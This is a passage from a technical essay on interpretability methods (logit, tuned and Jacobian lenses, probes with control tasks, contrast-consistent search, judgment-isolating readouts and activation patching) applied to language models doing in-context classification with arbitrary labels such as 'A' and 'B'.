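The experiment rules out only the first row. The second row fits the data well and is itself a kind of relabelling, in which the model translates a judgment into whatever label the prompt requires. The simplest explanation of the comparison is that the early accuracy on SST-2 comes from what "Positive" and "Negative" already mean.

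Gao and Gao's newer results suggest a mixture of two processes. When they used a concept's own words as labels, part of the margin followed the demonstrations and part followed word meaning. The same types of head as with "foo" and "bar" carried the first part, and the second part lay outside that circuit. So a model given permuted words seems to copy labels as it would with arbitrary ones, while a separate process pulls towards the familiar meaning.

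It is also unclear whether the older models could do the letter task. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023), a study of how information flows through demonstrations, found that GPT2-XL and GPT-J performed close to random guessing with semantically unrelated labels, and it switched to LLaMA-33B for an experiment that labelled film reviews "A" and "B". However, the study used only a few demonstrations, while Halawi and colleagues used up to 40. And if accuracy with swapped letters never rose above chance and then fell, it ended below chance, so the models had learned at least some of the mapping. Comparing final accuracy under both letter mappings would show how much. If the letters have no meaning of their own, the two accuracy curves should mirror each other around 50%, and any departure would measure how strongly the models associate "A" with praise independently of the demonstrations.

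### Labels that are only partly arbitrary

The paper's other toy task, Unnatural, uses ordinary descriptions of objects as labels, despite its name. The prompt lists three categories, "plant/vegetable", "sport" and "animal", and asks the model to sort objects into them, as in "onions: plant/vegetable" and "hockey: sport". Overthinking on Unnatural therefore provides no evidence about arbitrary labels. The ablation of the false induction heads doesn't either, because the researchers selected the heads on Unnatural and tested them on datasets that also kept their own labels.

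The film reviews in SST-2 give a more informative comparison. Halawi and colleagues ran GPT-J on them with 15 prompt formats that differ in both wording and labels.

| Labels | Formats | Accuracy with false demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive" and "Negative", or "good" and "bad" | 10 | Rises, then falls |
| "Yes" and "No", after the question "Positive Review?" | 1 | No such pattern |
| "True" and "False", after "Positive:" | 1 | No such pattern |
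| "5" and "0", as star ratings | 2 | No such pattern |
| "liked" and "hated" | 1 | Poor throughout, even with correct demonstrations |

All ten formats in which accuracy rose before it fell use words that express an opinion by themselves. In the four formats without the pattern, the label gets its meaning from the surrounding text. "Yes" stands for praise only because the prompt asks whether the review is positive, and "5" only because the prompt mentions stars. If the early signal consists largely of favourable text raising the score of favourable words, we would expect this split, and the letters "A" and "B" would be the extreme case. This explanation is again an inference, because the formats differ in layout as well as in labels, and one or two examples of each kind can't separate these influences. But the pattern clearly depends on how a prompt phrases the answer, even when the reviews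 and the required judgment stay the same.

The researchers also use the term "overthinking" loosely. In describing the formats, they look for a rise in accuracy followed by a decline, but SST-2-A/B counts as overthinking even though its early accuracy never beat chance. In that case, the term can refer only to the decline and doesn't mean that a correct answer appeared and then vanished.

### Bias in the logit lens, and the tuned lens

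Belrose and colleagues showed that logit lens readings, which the argument so far has taken at face value, can be badly wrong. They averaged the token probabilities that the lens gives at each layer over a large sample of text and compared the result with the averages at the model's output. If the lens merely showed a less certain version of the final prediction, the two averages should agree. In GPT-Neo-2.7B they differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the outputs of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and one with 12 billion differed by 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens often ranked the token the model had just read as the most likely next token in more than half the layers.

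Halawi and colleagues' calibration deals with part of this problem. If the lens adds a constant to the score of "A" for every review, the median rises by the same amount and the accuracy doesn't change. Calibration can't help when a layer stores the relevant information along directions that the output matrix doesn't read. Belrose and colleagues found that hidden states change format in this way between layers, often sharply at the last one.

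Their *tuned lens* inserts a learned translation before the output step:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the format of layer $\ell$ into the format of the final layer, and the vector $b_\ell$ approximates what the skipped layers add on average. Each layer has its own pair, and the model stays frozen. Training on ordinary text adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's output close to the full model's output, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The lens isn't trained on the correct labels of a classification task, so it can't learn the task from them, as a probe could. It is far less biased than the logit lens.

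The researchers also tested whether the lens relies on features the model also uses. They found the directions in the hidden state that most affected the tuned lens's output, erased each one inside the model, and measured how much the model's own output changed. At layer 18 of 24 in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89.

The tuned lens also showed overthinking in three models where the logit lens is too unreliable to use (BLOOM with 560 million parameters and GPT-Neo with 1.3 and 2.7 billion), so overthinking is not just an artefact of a crude decoder. On a three-class entailment dataset, accuracy with false demonstrations peaked at around 40–45% at an early layer in all three models and then fell to the random baseline. The peak is modest, since chance is 33%. The dataset's labels were "True", "False" and "Not sure",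 so these results provide no evidence about the letter variant.

### A letter requires the judgment and the mapping

The tuned lens might find "A" earlier than the logit lens does if an early layer already holds the letter in a format the logit lens can't decode. If the layer holds only the judgment, the tuned lens won't produce the letter either. In ordinary text, praise makes words such as "great" more likely to follow, but it doesn't generally make "A" more likely than "B", so training a lens on such text doesn't teach it to map "favourable" to either letter.

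The difficulty remains even when a layer contains everything needed to work out the letter. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a favourable review and $-1$ for an unfavourable one. Let $m$ be $+1$ when the prompt assigns "A" to favourable reviews and $-1$ when it assigns "B". The right letter is "A" whenever $s$ and $m$ have the same sign. Suppose that a middle layer stores $s$ and $m$ along two separate directions. Leaving out LayerNorm, a lens with fixed weights can then compute only a weighted sum,

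$$\text{logit}(\text{A}) - \text{logit}(\text{B}) = c + as + bm.$$

For a favourable review with $m=+1$, the sum must be positive, so $c+a+b>0$. For an unfavourable review with $m=-1$, the right letter is also "A", so $c-a-b>0$. Adding the two inequalities gives $c>0$. The two cases in which the right letter is "B" give $c<0$ by the same steps, so no choice of weights satisfies both conditions.

So a hidden state can contain both the judgment and the mapping in perfectly readable form, even though no linear lens can read the letter across the two mappings. The model can still produce the letter because its later layers aren't linear. Attention can use the class of the new review to select which label to retrieve, as Gao and Gao's label-reading heads do.

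This calculation explains how a chance-level reading for letters could arise, but it does not show whether the judgment was present. As a partial check with the same method, a researcher can keep the letters in the prompt and track the scores of "Positive" and "Negative" at each layer. A clear separation between the scores for positive and negative reviews would show that the layer distinguishes them in a form related to sentiment words, although this could still reflect mere association. Trained probes are a more direct check, and those of Tao and colleagues carried over between different label words in the middle layers.

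### The Jacobian lens

The tuned lens can also miss intermediate steps. It is trained to predict the model's final output, so it uses any information in the hidden state that helps, including information the model has not yet acted on. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, found that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the answer on tasks with an unstated intermediate step. The study proposed the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, as an alternative.

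The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes how a tiny change in a hidden state alters the final layer. Gurnee and colleagues compute it for many texts and positions and take the average:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $t$ is the position where the change occurs, and $t'$ is the same position or any later one. The average runs over both positions and 1,000 prompts of ordinary text. The lens therefore ranks the words that a hidden state would generally make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

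*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, explains the J-lens's advantage over the tuned lens. A lens fitted to the output picks up everything that tends to accompany a thought by the time the model finishes. A derivative measures what would follow if the thought were slightly stronger and nothing else changed, so it is less likely to pick up conclusions that the model has yet to draw. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the J-lens readout mathematically as an expectation over future outputs, and separates it into predictions of the next few tokens and predictions of a small number of concepts.

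An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues comes close to an arbitrary-label task. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 a history of choices between "A" and "B" that ended in "A", and told it that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat or switch, then reply with a single character. In the middle layers at the end of the prompt, the J-lens ranked words such as "repeat" highly in the happy version and words such as "switch" highly in the sad one. Although the prompt named both strategies, only the fitting one was strongly present. When the researchers swapped the components for these strategies between the two versions, the reply changed from "A" to "B" and from "B" to "A". The decision that determined the letter was therefore readable as a word before the model replied.

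The argument about letters still holds for the J-lens. It applies one fixed matrix per layer, so it has the same limit as the other two when the answer depends on combining a judgment with a mapping. But it offers a better way to look for words that name the judgment. On SST-2-A/B, this would mean searching for words like "positive" when the prompt uses only letters as labels, then testing whether changing the component for such a word changes the letter.

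Finding nothing in the readout would prove little, because a model can use information that the J-lens doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to continue passages of text with a fixed line width, which requires tracking how many characters each line contains. The model broke the lines in the right places on nearly every trial, but number words were almost entirely absent from the readout. When they asked for the count directly, the numbers appeared. A model may also tell praise from complaint automatically, without the readout showing it, when the prompt never asks about the distinction in words. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that it is most informative at roughly 38–92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

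Replications outside Anthropic have had mixed results. The invited review reports replicating the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, but two experiments failed, one on planning rhymes and one on arithmetic. The reviewer thought experimenter error or the weaker model might explain the failures. On questions with an unstated intermediate fact, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate fact, perhaps because the questions were too easy.

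In a blog-post replication on two much smaller models, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did clearly worse than the logit lens. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's final prediction. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. At the remaining layer, the J-lens was ahead by a median rank of about 220 to 221. Fitting the J-lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made no real difference. Recovering the next token is a poor test of a method meant to reveal the steps before it, but the J-lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which it ought to do well. The failure may not extend to larger models, since GPT-2 suits the logit lens unusually well and neither model has more than 355 million parameters. Still, it is a reason to check that the J-lens can recover a known intermediate step in GPT2-XL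 or GPT-J, the models behind much of the evidence on overthinking, before relying on it there.

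## Training probes to find the judgment

Researchers can train a probe to look for the judgment in layers where the logit lens favours neither label. Yang and colleagues estimated how separable the classes were by training a logistic classifier, a standard linear probe, to sort each layer's hidden states by class and testing it on states it had not seen. Adding eight demonstrations to the prompt changed the model's own accuracy by about 80 percentage points but the probe's accuracy only a little. The hidden states already separated the classes without demonstrations, but the model mostly failed to turn that separation into a label word.

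They also switched off attention heads. Removing the top 10% of induction heads lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 2.5% but left separability largely intact. Removing the same share of previous-token heads, which attend to the token before the current one, lowered accuracy to 33.1% and substantially reduced separability. A model can therefore lose nearly all its ability to produce the right label while a probe can still sort its hidden states by class. Accuracy also fell when the demonstrations used symbols such as "@" and "#" as labels, which Yang and colleagues attribute to weaker alignment with the output tokens.

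These findings depend on how reliable the probe is. Researchers train a probe on the correct answers, so it may learn to do the task on its own, using whatever information about the text remains in the hidden states.

### Control tasks and selectivity

If the hidden states lose no information about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. They trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had from its hidden state in ELMo, a 2018 language model. They then built a *control task* by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. ELMo's training could not have taught it these tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

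The *selectivity* of a probe is the difference between its two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with a layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network with a much smaller layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

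The large network beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task, but it also learns random tags almost as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining probes at the time, didn't reliably help.

Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property better. A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The probe may do well on the first layer because individual words are easier to recognise there. Even on an untrained network, a probe reached 96.3%, with a selectivity of 20.6. High probe accuracy on a layer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model computes the property there.

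Control tasks use arbitrary labels for a different purpose from the prompts with "A" and "B". In those prompts, the labels are given to the language model, which has to learn what they stand for, so high accuracy is a sign of the model's ability. In a control task, only the probe is trained on the random labels, so high accuracy indicates that the probe can memorise.

Critics have questioned how well the control measures the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that assigning each word a fixed random tag creates a fairly trivial task that looks nothing like natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes were run on a model with random weights, so the score depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead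 measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the hidden states, which removes the need to tune probes against a control. As of late 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents selectivity as a baseline.

The control also needs adapting for film reviews. Words recur, so a probe can memorise a random tag for "film" and reuse it. A review normally appears only once, so if each review had its own random label, any probe, however powerful, would score at chance on new reviews. For whole texts, the greater risk is that the probe detects a different property that happens to accompany the judgment in the training data.

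### When a probe finds the wrong property

Probes trained without correct answers are especially exposed to this risk. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced one such method, *contrast-consistent search*, in the hope of finding what a model knows without relying on its output or on human labels. The method turns each question into two texts, one for each possible answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe reads the hidden states and gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training minimises

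$$\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

over all the questions. The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second discourages the probe from giving both texts a probability near one half.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that these conditions don't single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether the question has more than ten words, a probe can output $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$, where $h$ is 1 when the property holds and 0 when it doesn't. The first term is then $[h-h]^2 = 0$, and the second is also zero because one of the two probabilities is zero. A probe that only detects whether the question has more than ten words would therefore satisfy both conditions perfectly. The proof doesn't establish which property training will find, since that depends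 on what is prominent in the hidden states.

To test this, the researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of half their film-review prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. They applied contrast-consistent search and two standard methods, clustering and principal component analysis, to hidden states from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. With ordinary prompts, all three methods recovered the sentiment of the reviews well, but with the added words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. The two standard methods reliably separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. Contrast-consistent search did the same in many runs, depending on the probe's random starting values.

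The hidden states still encoded the review's sentiment. When plotted, they grouped by both the added word and the sentiment, with the word more prominent, and a probe trained on correct answers worked well in all the experiments. The unsupervised methods had found the larger difference, which came from the added word.

A more realistic version added the opinion of a character named Alice, described as an expert whom everyone copies. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may instead have detected only whether the prompt's two uses of "positive" or "negative" matched. In a test on topics, Alice answered the worked examples correctly except those about companies. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes then gave her wrong answer on new company texts, while the two standard methods mostly gave the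 right topic.

Supervision avoids the problem only if the training data separate the competing properties. Suppose every prompt assigns "A" to favourable reviews. A probe trained on the final hidden states could learn to detect either that the review is favourable or that the model is about to write "A", with the same accuracy. The researcher has to change the mapping to find out which property the probe detects.

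Failure after such a change is ambiguous too, because any edit to a prompt can move the hidden states. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe trained on one prompt scored 0.77 to 0.83 out of 1 on that prompt's hidden states, but only 0.16 to 0.73 after the prompt changed. Adding padding of the same length lowered the scores similarly. A useful test must therefore show what changed in the hidden states.

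### One judgment, many instructions

In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the input fixed, changed only the instruction on how to answer, and compared the hidden states.

Their main task was judging whether an answer is correct. Each model first answered questions from four benchmarks covering school mathematics, science, academic subjects and trivia. In a new prompt, they then showed the model the question and its proposed answer and asked whether the answer was correct. Depending on the version, the model had to reply with "Yes" or "No", "True" or "False", a letter, a digit or a short sentence. Some versions reversed the labels, so that "B" meant correct and "A" incorrect, or "No" meant correct and "Yes" incorrect. In another version, they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*. The main results are averages over 14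 combinations of model and benchmark, using four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

The probe, which Jang and colleagues call a *readout*, is deliberately simple. They take the final layer's hidden state just before the model emits its label, and rescale each entry by its average and spread. The readout direction is the difference between two averages,

$$w = \mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{incorrect}},$$

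where the benchmark's answer key decides which proposed answers are correct. A new hidden state $h$ gets the score $w^\top h$, and a higher score means that the answer looks more correct. The researchers fitted $w$ under the ordinary Yes/No instruction, applied it unchanged elsewhere, and never tested it on questions used for fitting.

They avoided a more finely tuned probe because it transferred less well. When they let a logistic probe fit the Yes/No data more and more closely, its score on prompts where "B" meant correct fell from 0.81 to 0.62, while its score on Yes/No stayed between 0.79 and 0.84. The closely fitted probes had evidently picked up features specific to the Yes/No format.

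These scores are *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) values. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 means incorrect answers tend to score higher than correct ones. As with calibrated accuracy, a general preference for one label doesn't affect the result.

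The readout reached an AUROC of 0.815 under Yes/No. Changing the response symbols hardly mattered. The Yes/No readout was on average within 0.009 of a readout fitted directly to the new format, whether the responses were sentences or "A" and "B" in either assignment. But reversing the meaning of familiar words lowered AUROC substantially, to 0.640 when "No" meant correct and to 0.650 when the question asked whether the answer was incorrect.

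This difference is consistent with the argument for using arbitrary labels. "Yes" and "No" already express agreement and disagreement, so a readout fitted to them can mix the judgment with the direction for saying "Yes".

### Removing the expression of the judgment

An invented example shows how such a mixture fails and how to repair it. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first is 1 if the model judges the answer correct and −1 if incorrect. The second is 2 if the model is about to write "Yes" and −2 if "No". Under the ordinary instruction, a correct answer gives (1, 2) and an incorrect one gives (−1, −2). The readout direction is half the difference between them, $w = (1, 2)$; halving doesn't affect the ranking.

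When "No" means correct, the hidden states become (1, −2) and (−1, 2). The correct answer now scores $1 - 4 = -3$ and the incorrect one scores 3. The ranking is backwards, although the first entry is the same as before.

Subtracting the hidden states for the *same* answer under the two instructions gives (0, 4) for the correct answer and (0, −4) for the incorrect one. The judgment cancels out, and only the second entry, which concerns expression, remains. Removing that entry from $w$ leaves (1, 0), which gives the correct answer a score of 1 and the incorrect one −1 under both instructions.

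Jang and colleagues do the same with real hidden states. For each input $i$ they compute the paired difference $h_i^{(a)} - h_i^{(b)}$ between instructions $a$ and $b$. They centre these differences and use singular value decomposition to find the few directions along which they vary most. They keep as many directions as come out nearly the same from two separate halves of the data, typically eight. These directions, placed side by side as the columns of a matrix $E$, span the *expression subspace*. The corrected readout is

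$$w_{\text{isolated}} = (I - EE^\top)\,w.$$

Here $E^\top w$ measures how far $w$ points along each direction, $EE^\top w$ is the part of $w$ inside the subspace, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The formula subtracts the expression part, $EE^\top w$, from $w$. About half of the squared length of $w$ lay inside the subspace, yet removing that part did not lower the score under Yes/No.

The table gives average AUROC for the correctness task. The "emitted label" column ranks answers by the model's preference for the label that means correct. The last column uses a new readout fitted with correct answers under each instruction.

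| Instruction | Emitted label | Yes/No readout | Isolated readout | Newly fitted readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" means correct | 0.788 | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.815 |
| "A" means correct | 0.744 | 0.798 | 0.808 | 0.804 |
| "B" means correct | 0.726 | 0.792 | 0.805 | 0.801 |
| "0" means correct | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 |
| "False" means correct | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 |
| "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
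| Question asks if the answer is incorrect | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |

Isolation raises the score from 0.640 to 0.781 when "No" means correct, and its score nearly matches that of the newly fitted readout in every row. The researchers did not use the instructions in the last four rows to find the subspace. They repeated the test on two tasks, judging whether one statement follows from another and judging whether a response is safe. Negating the question lowered the readout's score to 0.504 on the first task and 0.480 on the second, and isolation brought it back up to 0.827 and 0.891.

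The method still needed examples of reversed meaning. For the correctness task, the paired differences came from five ordinary response formats and from negated questions on the other two tasks. When "No" meant correct, isolation reached only 0.722 with the five formats alone, compared with 0.777 with the negated questions alone, for which about three directions were enough. The expression subspace transfers to new tasks and new reversals, but varying only the response symbols would reveal only part of it.

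Only the subspace is "label-free", since $w$ comes from benchmark answers. A researcher who has such answers under both letter mappings can more simply fit one readout to the "A means correct" and "B means correct" data together. That readout scored 0.789 when "No" meant correct, slightly above the isolated readout. Mixing the two mappings in training seems to cancel much of the expression component, so it is a sensible precaution for any probe of an arbitrary-label task.

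### Where the instruction interferes

The researchers fitted a separate readout and subspace at five depths, again using the Yes/No instruction for the readout.

| Share of the layers passed | "Yes" means correct | "No" means correct | Negated question | Negated question, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.699 | 0.700 | 0.699 | 0.702 |
| 0.50 | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| 0.75 | 0.818 | 0.756 | 0.756 | 0.818 |
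| 0.90 | 0.813 | 0.648 | 0.632 | 0.811 |
| 1.00 | 0.815 | 0.640 | 0.650 | 0.802 |

Halfway through the network, the readout works almost equally well under all three instructions. By 90% of the depth, it has fallen to 0.648 and 0.632 under the two reversals but remains at 0.813 under the ordinary instruction. Preparing the label interferes with reading the judgment in the later layers. The judgment itself doesn't fade there, since the isolated readout stays level.

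The readout also reached 0.780 at half depth when "B" stood for correct, so a judgment can be readable in the middle layers whichever letter must express it. The chance-level logit-lens readings on SST-2-A/B don't rule this out for GPT-J, but the tasks differ, so this result doesn't establish that GPT-J had judged the film reviews by half depth.

Readouts fitted at different points in the prompt support the same order. The instruction came in two parts, first the question and then the allowed labels. A readout fitted at the end of the proposed answer, before the question, scored 0.741. One fitted between the question and the labels scored 0.812, and one fitted just before the response scored 0.818. Most of the information was therefore available before the labels appeared. But the direction changed after the question, since the readout fitted before it scored only 0.703 when applied unchanged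 after it.

The emitted labels and the plain readout both do badly under reversal, but on different models. On trivia questions, Qwen2.5-14B handled the negated question well, with an AUROC of 0.853 for its emitted labels. The plain readout scored only 0.174, almost a complete reversal, because the model was correctly preparing "No" where it would normally have prepared "Yes". The smaller Qwen2.5-7B seems often to have answered as if the question were not negated. Its labels scored 0.432 and the plain readout 0.684. The isolated readout scored 0.829 on the 14B model and 0.835 on the 7B. The plain readout's score is therefore not a reliable sign of whether a model follows the mapping.

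### Steering and controls

A probe can read information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used the readout direction, Jang and colleagues added it to the hidden states three quarters of the way through the model and measured the logit of the label meaning "correct" minus the logit of the other label. Adding one unit, equal to the normal spread of hidden states along the direction, raised this difference by 2.39 with Yes/No labels, by 1.30 when "A" meant correct, and by 0.46 when "B" did. Random directions and directions fitted to shuffled answers had almost no effect.

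If the direction carried only the judgment, its effect should be about equal under the two letter mappings, but it was 1.30 with "A" for correct and 0.46 with "B" for correct. If the effects of the judgment and a direct push towards "A" simply add, the judgment accounts for 0.88 (half the sum) and the push for 0.42 (half the difference). The effect on actual choices was modest. Moving from minus one unit to plus one raised the share of "correct" labels by 9.3 percentage points under Yes/No, but by only 4.3 and 2.7 points with the letters. At 90% of the model's depth, the effect with "B" for correct changed sign.

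This experiment used the plain direction $w$, so it connects the mixed readout to the model's output but doesn't show that the isolated part drives the output by itself. Jang and colleagues leave separate interventions on judgment and expression to future work.

Other controls tested whether the choice of subspace mattered. Their results are reported as medians, and by that measure the plain readout scores 0.694 on the negated question and the isolated readout scores 0.805. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the plain readout's score unchanged, and removing the directions along which the hidden states vary most lowered it by 0.087. Two standard methods for erasing all linear traces of which instruction the model received gave 0.695 and 0.689, so hiding the instruction isn't enough to improve the readout. Isolation still gave 0.784 when the researchers found the subspace using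 only inputs on which the model expressed the same judgment under both instructions, so the subspace doesn't depend on cases where the new instruction changed the model's judgment.

The result also held for models added later. The researchers wrote down their predictions for Gemma-2-9B before collecting its hidden states. Its readout fell to 0.545 on the negated question, and isolation brought it back up to 0.798. In Qwen2.5-32B, the readout fell to 0.42, while the isolated version came within 0.007 of a newly fitted one.

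Jang and colleagues report a separation in the hidden states but don't claim to have identified the mechanism that produces it. They tested only two-way judgments, answers of one token or one short sentence, and models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. An AUROC near 0.8 means about one pair in five is ranked in the wrong order. The emitted labels already reach 0.788 under the ordinary instruction, so isolation mainly recovers what we could learn by asking the model normally.

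The study stated every mapping in an instruction, so the models never had to infer one from demonstrations. Demonstrations also include labels for other inputs, which a model could copy, and the study did not test whether the same subspace would remove the influence of those labels.

### Correctness and the model's own opinion

A model's judgment is what it takes to be true, which can differ from a benchmark's answer key. To get closer to the judgment, Jang and colleagues also fitted a readout to each model's own Yes/No labels and then isolated it. Under the negated question, this readout predicted the model's ordinary Yes/No label with a median AUROC of 0.924, but its response to the negated question with only 0.675. Where the two responses expressed opposite judgments, the readout still predicted the ordinary one at 0.953. The hidden states thus retained an assessment that the model's response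 to the negated question contradicted.

A probe trained to detect correct answers may instead detect answers the model judges correct. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models answer questions about mathematics and film actors, then judge whether their own answers were correct. These judgments usually match actual correctness, so the two can be separated only by looking at right answers the model rejects and wrong answers it endorses. Lu computed the difference between the average hidden states for correct and incorrect answers on one subject, then used that direction to score answers on the other. In all eight comparisons, it tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones, with AUROC values from 0.567 to 0.874.

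Belief was also a more stable signal than correctness across subjects. The direction Lu fitted to belief kept its expected order in all eight transfers, while the direction for correctness scored below chance in all of them. To check that the words "Yes" and "No" weren't responsible, Lu asked for the models' beliefs on two more benchmarks with the arbitrary labels "X" and "Y", assigning the labels both ways. The belief direction still did better in all 16 comparisons, and clearly better in 12.

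This is encouraging for anyone looking for a judgment, but it weakens claims that a probe has found hidden *truth*. The test covered only questions that a model answered both rightly and wrongly, and only cases where it was confident in its belief. Lu adds that the signal may reflect commitment to an answer as much as any check that the answer is correct.

### Telling roles, answers and upcoming words apart

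Testing a probe under a changed rule can also show when one kind of information replaces another. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style network from scratch on short patterns of arbitrary tokens. The pattern "k m k" follows the rule ABA, and "k m m" follows ABB. After such an example, the network receives two new tokens and must complete the same pattern by repeating the token in role A under ABA or the token in role B under ABB.

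The researchers varied the order of a fixed pair of new tokens and trained a probe, under one rule, to predict whether a particular token in the pair was the right answer. Under that rule, a probe can succeed by detecting either the token's role or the answer. Under the other rule, these two strategies give opposite predictions.

| Layers | Probe follows the token's role | Probe follows the right answer |
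|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 71% | 29% |
| 6 | 27% | 73% |
| 7 to 11 | 0% | 100% |

Testing under a single rule would not have revealed this switch. The same design would suit film reviews. Researchers could train a probe with "A" for favourable, then test it with "B" for favourable, to see whether it follows the sentiment or the letter. However, the division may be this clean partly because of the setting. Li and Webb's network performed only this task, and it applied the rule by a different mechanism from the one earlier work had found in pretrained language models.

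Even a probe that tracks the answer may be detecting only the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied models that write out their reasoning and mention several candidate answers on the way. They took the hidden state just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, when the right one had not yet appeared. They trained one probe on these states to identify the candidate about to be mentioned, and another to identify the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B on a synthetic reasoning task, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. The second was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar.

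The low score for the final answer doesn't prove that the model hadn't settled on one. The probe recovered an artificial answer signal that Han and colleagues added to the hidden states, even at a tenth of full strength, but a natural signal could be weaker or take another form. The pattern also reversed on multiple-choice questions with Qwen3-8B, where both targets were readable but the final answer was much easier to read, including at points before the model had mentioned any option. The model, task, positions and type of probe all differed, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

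Researchers usually probe an arbitrary-label prompt at the colon directly before the label, where the next word and the final answer are the same letter. A probe that finds "A" there may be detecting only that the model is about to write "A". To avoid this confusion, researchers can probe for the sentiment under both letter mappings or read the hidden state before the prompt defines the letters.

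## Swapping activations between prompts with different labels

When a probe finds both the sentiment and the letter in a hidden state, it doesn't show which of them the later layers use. To find out, a researcher has to change the state and see what happens to the output. Jang and colleagues did this by steering along a judgment direction, which adds a vector that the researcher constructs. An *activation swap* (also called activation patching or interchange intervention) instead uses a state that the model itself produced. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from one run into the same layer of the other, and lets the second run continue. If the output changes as predicted, the copied state contained the relevant information and the later layers used it.

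Tao and colleagues began swapping activations after a pilot study with probes. They trained one probe per layer to read the answer from Gemma-7B, a Google model with 28 layers, on a textual entailment task with the labels "true" and "false". On prompts with other label words, the probes remained accurate in layers 15 to 20 but fell to chance in the last eight. This suggested that the middle layers hold the answer in a common format and that later layers convert it into a particular word. They treated this result only as a reason to run a causal test.

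### A word that neither prompt would produce

The test uses a source prompt and a receiving prompt. In the source prompt, the demonstrations label a pair of sentences "true" if the first entails the second and "false" if it doesn't. The receiving prompt uses "cat" and "dog" for the same two classes. Suppose the model answers "true" to the source's test pair $x_s$ and "dog" to the receiving prompt's test pair $x_r$. If $I$ is the inference function, which forms the answer, and $V$ is the verbalization function, which puts it into the labels of the prompt, then

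$$V_{\text{true/false}}(I(x_s)) = \text{“true”}, \qquad V_{\text{cat/dog}}(I(x_r)) = \text{“dog”}.$$

Now the researchers copy the source's hidden state at the last token into the receiving run. If the copied state holds $I(x_s)$ and the remaining layers carry out $V_{\text{cat/dog}}$, the result should be

$$V_{\text{cat/dog}}(I(x_s)) = \text{“cat”}.$$

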